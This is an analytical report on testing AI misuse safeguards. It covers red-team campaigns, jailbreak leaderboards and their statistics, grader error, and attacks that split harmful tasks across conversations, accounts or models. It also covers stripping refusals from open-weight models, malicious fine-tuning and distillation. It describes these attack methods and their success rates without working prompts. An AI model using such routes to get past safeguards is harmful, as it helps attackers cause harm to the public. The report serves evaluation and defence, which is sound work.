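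Attackers can also sometimes repair an attack after the safeguards change. Trajectory Labs had developed its browser attack against an earlier version of Fable 5's safeguards. After Anthropic changed them, Trajectory Labs needed five days to make the attack work again, according to Anthropic. It then spent about five more days on an automated method that AISI had announced in February 2026, but didn't find a universal jailbreak. A five-day delay is useful against a casual attacker, but a group with a two-year project could accept many such delays.

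### Why campaigns fall short

The campaigns are short compared with the efforts they are supposed to imitate. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, and found that the time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. A developer facing competition has a reason not to delay launch for more testing. It can continue testing after launch, as Anthropic did, but by then the public has the model.

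Suitable testers are also scarce, because they need to understand both the dangerous subject and the ways of attacking a model. A chemist may not know how to get past a classifier, and an expert jailbreaker may not notice that the extracted recipe is wrong. In July 2025, a team from the American centre, CAISI, that included experts in computer security and in AI agents found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The team at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless, but then combined them with an attack on the AI itself and could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Although this attack threatened the user rather than helping a user cause harm, tests against misuse also need a mix of skills.

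Confidentiality makes the results hard for outsiders to use. The institute shared its findings mainly with governments and companies until it published its trends report, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report does not name the two systems in its fortyfold comparison. In May 2026, The Star described how four of the institute's experts got a chatbot to give them instructions for making anthrax, partly by sending it thousands of automated requests. The New York Times agreed not to name the chatbot. Secrecy makes sense while a weakness remains open, but once the developer has fixed it, customers and lawmakers would benefit from knowing which systems broke easily.

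The instructions that testers receive also influence what they try. Feffer and colleagues took instructions from five real exercises, including ones by Anthropic, Meta and the UK institute, and rewrote them to cover three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets. An AI model used each set to write 100 attacks, which the researchers ran against five open-weight models, for 22,500 attacks in all.

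The attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named either a broad harm or a very specific one than when they named something in between. They also succeeded more often with short or long instructions than with medium-length ones. Success was more common when the instructions included examples and less common when they defined the harm.

The attackers in this experiment were AI models following instructions written for people, so human testers might respond differently. The results on length, examples and definitions are also weaker than the large number of attacks suggests, because the researchers deliberately varied the harm but took those other features from five original texts that differed in many ways at once. This evidence is too weak to justify removing definitions of harm from a real campaign.

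Testers mostly look for what they have been told to look for. Anthropic pointed its contractors towards a set of example tasks for Fable 5, so their failed attacks are evidence mainly about tasks of that kind. Feffer and colleagues want developers to publish the instructions they give testers, and argue that results are uninterpretable without them. That is much closer to the truth for failed attacks than for successful ones, which prove a weakness whatever the tester had read.

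### Whether it is theatre

An earlier survey, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (2024), found that red-teaming lacked structure and common standards. Feffer and colleagues argued that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", a display that reassures people without protecting them.

The UK institute's work with OpenAI is good evidence that red-teaming is not only for show. The institute found ways around the moderation system, OpenAI closed them, and the institute judged the safeguards substantially stronger afterwards. Even a campaign with weak testers can protect people if it leads to repairs, but only against the weaknesses the testers find.

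The charge is stronger when a developer can explain away any result. Anthropic published the UK institute's partial success against Fable 5 and the limits of its own bounties, which is more candid than testing done for show would require. But it stated its expectation of "several days" in the same document as the results, and did not say there which result would have delayed the launch. If a developer publishes that condition before testing starts, outsiders can check whether the campaign could have stopped a release.

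## Automated attacks and what a clean result proves

Human red teams are hard to compare because each has different people, time limits and methods. Software can send the same attacks to every model and count how many work. It can also sample attacks at random, which lets testers draw conclusions about attacks that nobody tried.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, made such a comparison in the summer of 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers tested 1,500 of these combinations, which they call variants. Software drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

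The variants carried 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Half of the requests are technical, and outside experts checked that they made scientific sense and had little legitimate use. Subject experts did not rate the other half, which openly state a harmful aim.

Testing every variant on every request would have taken 540,000 queries per model, so the researchers filtered the variants in three rounds. In each domain, they first tried each variant on eight requests and kept it only if it got real help with at least four. They then tried the remaining variants on 24 new requests and kept those that succeeded on at least half. Finally, they tried the variants that were left on all 72 requests and counted any that succeeded on at least 54 (75%) as a universal jailbreak.

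| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert-chosen variants | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |

This table includes any variant that worked in at least one domain. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the result by saying that a $58 attack on Grok 4.5 worked "across every domain we tested". Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5 with either set of variants.

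The researchers also sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave real help at least once with 15 of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Fable 5 with none. A user could therefore get a few of Grok's harmful answers just by repeating the request.

The expert's variants worked far more often than the random ones, but they mostly exploited the same weaknesses. Where random variants did well in a domain, the expert's almost always did too. This is embarrassing for SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind, because they could have found those weaknesses without hiring an expert. FAR.AI's averages imply that it spent about $3,700 on the random search against Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on the one against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

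Those averages divide the total spending by the number of jailbreaks found. A real attacker may need only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for someone who tests variants one at a time and stops at the first reliable success. That estimate depends on:

- the price of each query
- how often variants work
- how many of the successes are near-copies of each other
- how many queries it takes to be confident that a jailbreak is reliable

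By this measure, a universal jailbreak for one domain cost between $102 and $206 on Grok 4.5, and between $307 and $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology. Both measures rank the models in the same order. They cover only the fees for using the model and assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so a beginner would have to spend more.

The leaderboard also doesn't measure everything that makes a jailbreak useful. The researchers checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct or more helpful than a textbook. All the jailbreak attempts were ordinary chat exchanges, so the hacking results don't show whether a jailbroken model would carry out a cyberattack itself.

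### A minimum standard

FAR.AI turned its test into a minimum standard for safeguards. A developer meets it if no known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks reliably gets usable help with hacking or mass-casualty weapons. FAR.AI recommends defences that other developers have already described publicly and deployed, including filters, probes and monitors that read the model's reasoning.

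A model that fails the standard lacks protection that competitors already have. Passing is much weaker evidence that a model is well protected, because the standard covers only some attacks. FAR.AI says the standard doesn't certify a model as secure.

FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. That would push developers with weak safeguards to improve them, but it would also give them a reason to block those 67 building blocks and little else. FAR.AI held some attacks back and plans to revise the standard as attacks change, which should make such narrow fixes harder to rely on.

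### Attacks that adapt to the target

Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks, which use the target's responses to search for something that works, because running such a search for every variant and request would have taken too many resources. They acknowledge that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore don't cover the attacks most likely to succeed against them.

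In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that beat two leading classifiers, using a few hundred dollars and more than 600,000 queries for each, on accounts exempt from bans. A company that watched for mass querying might have stopped it. The two classifiers were also older than the ones on Fable 5, which withstood the same method when Trajectory Labs tried it. Still, the attack shows that even when random search is expensive, another method may not be.

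In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence measured how much adapting helps an attacker. The study used software to attack three Anthropic models with the same 7,826 harmful requests.

| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, six per request | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
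| One rewording, with no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

On Fable 5, the fixed disguises produced 17 harmful answers in 46,956 attempts, while adaptive search produced 393 from 7,826 requests. The search could send many prompts for each request, so these aren't success rates per prompt. But an attacker who wants a particular answer cares more about whether the search finds it than about how many prompts it takes.

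These results don't show that Fable 5 would help someone make a weapon. Franco's requests range from hate speech to copyright infringement, and many fall outside the areas Anthropic guards most closely. Both Fable models gave almost no help with exploiting software flaws or making ransomware. Franco also counted success on single requests, so an attack that got one answer might have failed on the next request.

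The newest of the three models did worst. On the two types of attack that Franco ran in full against all three, 2.72% of attempts succeeded on Fable 5, 5.76% on Opus 4.8 and 8.19% on Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the increase from Fable 5. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a new version is as robust as the last one.

Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 against adaptive search mostly because it declined to reply more often, responding to 56% of attempts compared with Opus 4.8's 91%. When either model responded, the attack succeeded about 10% of the time. Refusing more often does protect against misuse, but a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on any test that counts only successful attacks. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that accounts for this by combining how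 well models refuse harmful requests, including under common attacks, with how well they answer harmless ones. FAR.AI's leaderboard doesn't account for excessive refusal.

### Different meanings of success

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives more recent results than FAR.AI's leaderboard. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, collects attacks through public competitions, for which it has paid more than $1 million in prizes. It estimates the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. Its figures for three models released in November 2026 are:

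| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |

Gray Swan's latest competition, held from 16 to 27 November, covered 24 models. Attacks succeeded least often against GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3% of attempts, and most often against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 11.4%.

An earlier Gray Swan challenge, run with the UK institute in 2025, tested whether participants could make AI agents break the rules set for their task, for instance by revealing private data. Participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, and more than 60,000 succeeded. The results show how easily outsiders could turn agents against the people using them, but they are little evidence of whether a user could get help with a weapon.

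All three sources report attack success, but they count different things:

| Test | What counts as a success | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's leaderboard | One variant works on at least 75% of the requests in a domain | How common and how cheap reusable jailbreaks are |
| Gray Swan's tracker | One attempt gets past the safeguards | How often a single attempt works |
| 2025 challenge | One attack makes an agent break a rule | How often a crowd can misdirect agents |

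A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose a model complies with 5% of attempts more or less at random, whatever the attacker writes. FAR.AI would find no universal jailbreak, because no variant would come close to 75%, but Gray Swan would report a fairly high rate. Now suppose a second model has a single flaw that only one attacker in 10,000 discovers, but that works on everything once found. Gray Swan's rate would be close to zero, and FAR.AI's random search would probably miss the flaw too. The second model would be much more dangerous if a group with a long project used it.

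### What zero successes in 1,000 prove

If a fraction *p* of all variants work, and a tester draws *n* of them independently at random, the chance that every one fails is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 1,000 draws, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. A tester who sees no successes can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.3% of variants work. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of draws.

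That sounds reassuring until one multiplies it by the number of possible variants. In a space of 100 million, 0.3% is 300,000 working jailbreaks.

| Share of variants that work | Working variants in 100 million | Chance that 1,000 random draws find none |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000,000 | Less than 0.01% |
| 0.3% | 300,000 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 90% |

The true number may well be zero, but the test can't distinguish a model with no working variants from one with 10,000. To lower the limit from 0.3% to 0.03%, the tester would need 10,000 draws without a success.

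FAR.AI spread its draws evenly over 23 basic types of attack, about 43 per type, which differs slightly from the simple random sample that this calculation assumes. If none of the 43 draws for a type works, the rule gives an upper limit of about 7% on that type's success rate. One type of attack could therefore work much more often than the overall limit of 0.3% suggests and still show no successes.

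The calculation doesn't apply to the expert's 500 variants, because the expert chose them, but they may be the better evidence. The expert's variants were 12 to 26 times as likely as random ones to work on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so their complete failure on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger evidence than the failure of 500 more random variants would be.

The $14,000 figure also comes from the rule of three. If at most 0.3% of variants work, an attacker who draws them at random will need at least 333 on average to find one. Timm and colleagues multiply this by the cost of testing each variant and conclude with 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,000. This is too strong, because the figure is an average and some attackers will find a working variant sooner. If 0.3% of variants work, an attacker has a 26% chance of finding one within the first 100.

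The paper's tables also give the same figure, $14,200, for every combination of model and domain in which no attack succeeded, even though the formula includes each model's price. The figure is therefore better read as a shared lower limit for this kind of search than as an estimate of what it costs to break Fable 5.

Testers can also report "no universal jailbreaks" after getting harmful answers. One variant dropped out after succeeding on three of the first eight requests, and another dropped out after reaching the last round and succeeding on 53 of 72.

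### From one attempt to many

Attackers rarely stop after one attempt. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Applied to Gray Swan's figures for chemical weapons, this gives:

| Model | One attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 69% | 99.7% |
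| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 37% | 90% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 25% | 76% |

The difference between the models matters a lot to someone who tries 20 times and much less to someone who tries 100 times. For a group that can make thousands of attempts, all three rates lead to nearly the same outcome, unless the developer stops the group first.

Real attempts are not independent, however, so the true chance can be lower or higher. If 5.7% of attacks always worked and the rest never did, someone who picked one attack at random and sent it 20 times would have only a 5.7% chance of success, while someone who picked 20 different attacks at random would have the full 69%. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than 69%, and one whose account the developer closes after the fifth attempt will do worse.

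Attackers also differ in skill. Gray Swan reports 157,308 successes in 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, or 2.8%. If every attempt had that chance, a person who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once 94% of the time. The 4,508 participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, but only 1,179 ever succeeded. Many of the others may have given up early, but those who succeeded did so 133 times each on average. This suggests that the 2.8% combines a large group with little chance of success and a small group with a good chance. A well-resourced attacker would try to hire from the small group, so the average probably understates what such an attacker could do.

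### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A tester can learn more from a clean result by recording how close each attack came to working, not just counting successes. Suppose two classifiers each block 1,000 attacks, and each blocks anything it scores above 0.5. If the lowest score was 0.95 from the first classifier and 0.51 from the second, no attack came close to passing the first, but an attacker may need only a few more tries to get past the second.

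In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimated the probability that a model would produce a particular harmful output for each query in a small test set, even when that probability was tiny. The highest probabilities rose predictably as the set grew, so the researchers could forecast the highest probabilities among up to a thousand times as many queries.

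This forecast is useful to a developer who wants to know what will go wrong when millions of ordinary people use a model. It is less useful against a determined attacker, because it depends on later queries resembling the tested ones, and such an attacker looks for different ones.

### When the grader is wrong

All these rates depend on which answers count as real help. FAR.AI had too many answers for people to read, so it used a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, to score each one on how much it helped, how relevant it was and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer had to pass on all three to count.

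Five members of FAR.AI's red team then graded 600 answers by hand. Compared with their verdicts, the automated grader had missed 23.6% of the real successes and had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures. If it makes those errors at the same rate everywhere, the success rate it reports is:

measured rate = 0.764 × true rate + 0.023 × (1 − true rate)

A measured rate of 75% then corresponds to a true rate of about 98%, so FAR.AI would in effect have required a jailbreak to work on nearly every request before calling it universal. Even a perfect jailbreak would score an average of 55 out of 72, just above the 54 it needed, and would fall short by chance about a third of the time.

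The problem may be worse in biology, where the grader missed 33% of real successes. At that rate, a perfect jailbreak would average 48 out of 72 and usually fail the test. This may partly explain why random search found no biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It is unlikely to be the whole reason, because both companies' systems blocked more than 80% of the plain biology requests before the model wrote anything. The grader also passed ten of the expert's biology jailbreaks on an older model, Grok 4.3, so it doesn't miss a third of successes in every case.

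There is another reason to doubt that the error rates are uniform. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, FAR.AI deliberately checked about as many apparent failures as apparent successes. Of the 206 apparent failures, 58 (28%) were real successes, and of the 194 apparent successes, 188 (97%) were real. If those shares hold for a jailbreak with a measured rate of 75%, its true rate is:

0.75 × 0.97 + 0.25 × 0.28 = 0.80, or 80%

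The true rate could therefore be between about 80% and 98%, depending on which assumption is more accurate. Under either assumption, FAR.AI found fewer universal jailbreaks than it would have with a perfect grader.

Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed jailbreaks, but they do not correct their counts. They argue that the errors don't affect the ranking, because the grader's error rates were similar across models. That is convincing for Grok and Gemini, where the grader missed 23% and 25% of real successes. For Claude and GPT models, the miss rate is unknown, because the reviewers checked 100 answers from Opus 4.7 and 100 from GPT-5.5 and in the end judged that none was a real success.

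False alarms matter more when real successes are rare. If 1% of attempts succeed, a grader with FAR.AI's error rates will report about 3%, and three quarters of the successes it reports will be false. FAR.AI could tolerate this because a few false alarms can't raise a variant's measured success rate to 75%. A tracker that reports rates of 1.4% for one model and 2.3% for another needs a much more accurate grader, or the difference may come from grading errors.

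Franco tried to reduce such errors by having five AI models, each from a different company, review every apparent success. An answer counted as a success only if at least four of them judged it harmful. Of the same 6,840 answers, GPT-6 Astra Pro judged 66.5% harmful and Gemini 3.8 Flash 20%. A study that used just one of these graders could therefore have reported three times as many successes as a study that used the other, even if the attacks and the models attacked were the same.

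The panel saw only the answers that the first automated scorer had flagged, so it could correct false positives but not harmful answers the scorer had missed. Franco also changed that scorer for adaptive attacks on Fable 5.1, which may account for some of the difference between Fable 5.1 and the earlier models, even though the same panel reviewed all three.

### How long a result lasts

A developer can change a product's safeguards without releasing a new model. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. SecureBio now regularly repeats a test of 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless, on models from ten developers.

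Between 6 October and 5 November 2026, most models' scores hardly changed. But one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to 57%. That probably helped biologists, but when safeguards change that much, earlier tests of whether attacks can get past them may no longer apply.

FAR.AI tested the four models in the week of 29 June and the week of 13 July. Any change to their safeguards since then could have opened or closed a gap. FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as developers release new models, but tests at release can't catch changes made between releases. To catch those, a tester would have to repeat the attacks regularly, as SecureBio does with its prompts.

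## Covering attacks that spread across accounts, models and time

Most safeguard tests score what one model does in one conversation, which testers can repeat thousands of times, grade with software and compare across models. These tests also match how the safeguards work, since a classifier usually reads one exchange or one conversation before deciding whether to block it.

A group with staff and money can split a project among ten people, each using a separate account. It can also send each question to whichever company's model will answer it, run an open-weight model on its own computers, or wait for a new release. A good result in a test that leaves out these options doesn't show that such a group would fail.

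### Dividing a harmful task

In the school example, a pupil who can't get the homework assistant to write an essay might ask for an outline one day and a sample paragraph on each point over the following week. Each message looks like a request for an explanation, but the pupil ends up with an essay.

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, tried something similar in 2026 on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. They tested 204 harmful requests on each of four models that can run Copilot, for a total of 816 attempts. According to The Next Web's *Researchers broke GitHub Copilot's safety by hiding harm in a workflow*, Copilot complied with 8 when asked directly, and with all 816 when the researchers spread each request over the steps of an ordinary coding project. Two experts confirmed that all 816 answers were unsafe, though unsafe answers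 aren't necessarily useful. The four models were mid-2026 or older versions of Claude and Gemini, so the result doesn't cover the stronger classifiers on Fable 5.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) measured whether the whole harmful task succeeded. The researchers wrote 253 tasks for AI agents in a simulated company, such as falsifying audit records or changing salaries. An AI model then divided each task into about six parts, and the agents worked on each part with no memory of the others. Six of the seven agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88% to 96% of the tasks when given them whole, but only 6% to 17% when given them in parts. When a divided attack failed, it was usually because the agent made a mistake, not because it refused.

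Part of that effect may come from dividing the task and part from hiding the earlier parts. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) separated the two by giving nine models the same parts in different ways. Average success was 18.7% when the parts came in a single request, 26% in one long conversation and 37.4% in separate conversations. Two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were not noticeably easier to misuse this way.

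| Test | Success with the whole task at once | Success with the task divided |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot, four models | 1% | 100% |
| Kothamasu and colleagues, six of seven agents | At most 2.8% | 43% to 68% |
| Isak and Dressman, average of nine models | 18.7% | 37.4% in separate conversations |

The rows aren't comparable because each team counted success differently. Kothamasu and colleagues required every part of the harm to occur, while Isak and Dressman required only half the components. Neither team tested a weapon capable of mass casualties.

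Well-resourced attackers already divide their work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations in 2025 and broke into a handful of them. Kothamasu and colleagues cite the campaign as a real case of attackers splitting an operation into phases and smaller tasks.

### What a test of whole tasks would need

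To test whether a divided attack works, testers have to build an environment where it can run, then check whether the harm occurred. Kothamasu and colleagues used real database, messaging and file-storage software, which they reset before each task. They ran the tasks one at a time because parallel runs would have interfered with each other. The divided tasks took about 36 hours per model, compared with 15 for the undivided ones, and the researchers ran the strongest models only once to save money.

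For three quarters of their checks, software could inspect the simulated company for evidence such as a false record. Biology has no equivalent check because nobody can safely test whether a set of answers would produce a working pathogen. Experts would have to read all the answers together and judge whether a person could use them, which is slower and less certain.

A tester should also record when the safeguards react. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 set-ups of automated monitors on about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work. The best monitors scored 0.95 at telling divided attacks from harmless work, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But all of them were poor at raising the first alarm after the agent's first harmful step but before the harm was complete. An alarm raised after an agent has sent stolen data comes too late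 to prevent the theft. The monitors could also flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts, far more than a company with millions of users could review.

Those monitors could read the whole transcript, but if an attacker uses several accounts, the developer first has to work out which accounts belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against attackers whose accounts the service couldn't link. Every defence either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many honest users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which a reseller shared one account among more than a dozen unrelated customers. A record of everything that account had asked for would have mixed up their projects.

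The obvious test is to give a red team fifty accounts under different names and a harmful task split into parts, then count how many parts the team completes before the developer links the accounts. Anthropic's testing of Fable 5 covered part of this, because testers had to get the model to complete whole hacking tasks. But no developer appears to have published pre-release results from a test in which it had to work out for itself which accounts were sharing a harmful task.

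### Combining several models

An attacker can also use one company's model for the difficult parts of a task and another's for the parts that look harmful. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) demonstrated this with models that are now long out of date. It used 300 tasks, each calling for a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, refused nearly all of them and completed none. Llama 2 70B, a weaker open-weight model, usually attempted them but succeeded only about 3% of the time. When Claude wrote a secure program and Llama added the flaw, the combination succeeded 43% of the time.

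In this experiment, Claude wrote secure programs, which is ordinary work that its developer would not want to block, so it would have scored perfectly on a safeguard test of Claude alone. The exact rates are uncertain because Jones and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge the programs, but the jump from 3% to 43% is too large for judging errors to explain.

Criminals now combine models often enough that developers have noticed. Anthropic found a network of more than 20 fake dating apps that used Claude to chat with users, a second company's model to give paid workers suggested replies, and an image model to make profile pictures. There was little sign of the fraud in any single Claude chat.

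To measure this route, a tester would give a team every model on the market and record the best result from any combination. The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten models make 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more. Jones and colleagues tested 15 pairs and had about 12,000 outputs to grade, and they considered it too expensive to have human experts do the grading. Academic researchers have measured a few pairs, but developers' published safeguard tests focus on their own models.

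### Switching to the weakest model

An attacker doesn't need to combine models if one capable model has poor safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that in the summer of 2026, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attacks, while breaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300.

FAR.AI had found even weaker safeguards in May. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, through DeepSeek's own online service. The model refused every direct harmful request, but three attacks that required little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The attacks took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours of work. The quickest was a jailbreak already published for the previous DeepSeek model,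 and it worked unchanged.

Some jailbreaks make a model's answers much worse, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding when jailbroken. Its perfect record on direct requests was therefore almost useless for predicting how it would respond to an attacker.

Switching to a model with weaker safeguards helps a user less if that model is also less capable. Anthropic found that a researcher outside the United States had used Claude over several weeks for work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. All the exchanges took place on two old, weak models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of research. Anthropic estimates that the two models gave mostly clerical help. The classifiers succeeded in this case, but that depended on the researcher having no stronger model to use, and an open-weight model from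 another company might have been one.

A useful measure would be how capable the strongest model is that an attacker can break for a given sum, such as $1,000. FAR.AI's leaderboard lists the cost of breaking four models, and capability tests measure how strong models are, but nobody appears to publish the two together. A developer can't lower this number on its own if a competitor's model determines it.

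### Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model

Someone who runs DeepSeek-V4-Pro on their own computers doesn't need a jailbreak. Filters, account checks and monitoring are separate programs that a company runs on its servers, so a person with a copy of the model can leave them out. The training to refuse is part of the model, but anyone with the files can undo it with further training. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that attackers can do this cheaply.

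As Zhang explains, once people have downloaded a model's files, the developer can't see how they use the model, update its safeguards or shut it down. The developer can release a safer version, but an attacker will keep the old one.

Removing a model's refusals doesn't make it more capable. Kothamasu and colleagues gave their 253 tasks to a small Llama model with its refusals removed. It refused none of the tasks but also completed none. How much this route matters therefore depends on how capable open-weight models are.

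In late 2026, the best open-weight models are still months behind the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI earlier put the gap at six months to a year, according to Zhang. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, so if that gap holds, an open-weight model will match it between March and September 2027. Closed models will have improved by then, but the open-weight model will be enough for an attacker who needs only Astra's abilities.

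For some uses, open-weight models may already be good enough for attackers. In Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 available now on Fireworks*, two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and a newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro, solved 68% and 54% of 697 security tasks, while GPT-5.5 solved 48% and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 6%. These figures suggest how much an attacker without special permission could get done with each model. They don't show that Opus is less able at hacking, because closed models may block such work, as Fireworks, which sells access to open-weight models, points out. Combining open-weight models may help attackers further. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different* found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro added little in a hacking test by itself but a good deal when paired with GLM 5.1, another open-weight model.

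Before releasing an open-weight model, a developer can try to strip out its safeguards and then test what the model can do. This is the right test for an open-weight model, because a jailbreak rate measured on the original files is weak evidence about a retrained copy. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. According to Zhang, the larger gpt-oss model came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's closed model o3 on a test of hands-on biology knowledge and troubleshooting, and leading open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. OpenAI concluded that the release could add to biological risk.

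### Retraining through the developer's own service

Some companies let customers retrain a closed model. The customer uploads examples, such as good replies to complaints, and the company adjusts a private copy of the model. Examples that teach the copy to comply with every request may undo its training to refuse harmful ones.

FAR.AI's *Illusory Safety* (2025) found that retraining could weaken the safeguards of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then let customers retrain. All three are now obsolete, and more recent public results are scarce, so it is unclear how well the companies' current services would resist such retraining.

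The company has more control here than over an open-weight model because it can inspect the training examples, keep its filters running on the retrained copy, or not offer retraining for its strongest models. A tester could check these defences by submitting harmful examples, including disguised ones, and measuring how often the retrained copy helps with harmful requests while the filters are on. Outside researchers have done parts of this. Results from testing only the standard model before release don't apply to the copies customers make.

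### Copying a model by asking it questions

In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, which transfers some of the stronger model's skill. Developers often do this with their own models, but distilling another company's model without permission can enable misuse, because the copy probably won't have the original's safeguards and whoever made it may release it for anyone to download.

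Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude through distillation. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer might send. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it.

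Later reports describe larger campaigns. In September, Anthropic said it had found more of them, from seven Chinese labs, and one operation linked to Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic competes with these companies, but the NSA, CISA and FBI make similar charges against six companies in a joint advisory (2026), and add that the companies spread their requests over several providers to avoid detection.

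These campaigns targeted skills such as coding, reasoning and tool use, and in its February account Anthropic doesn't accuse the three companies of seeking weapons knowledge. Still, they are the best available evidence of what a well-funded organisation can do with accounts. A safeguard that relies on banning a user after several suspicious requests would barely slow an attacker with 20,000 accounts.

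Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that the company's new defences have cut the data that copiers collect by around 90% to 99%. If a campaign of 151 million exchanges lost 90% of its data, it would be left with the equivalent of about 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as the three companies' campaigns in the February account combined. A 99% loss would leave it with 1.5 million.

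That estimate concerns real campaigns against released models. Before release, testers could collect as many of a model's answers as a fixed budget allows, train a small model on them, and test which dangerous skills the small model has gained. No developer appears to have published such a test.

### Stealing the model's files

A thief who takes a closed model's weights can do everything with them that the owner of an open-weight model can, without waiting for open-weight models to catch up. A helpful-only model would be even more useful to steal, because the thief wouldn't need to remove any refusals.

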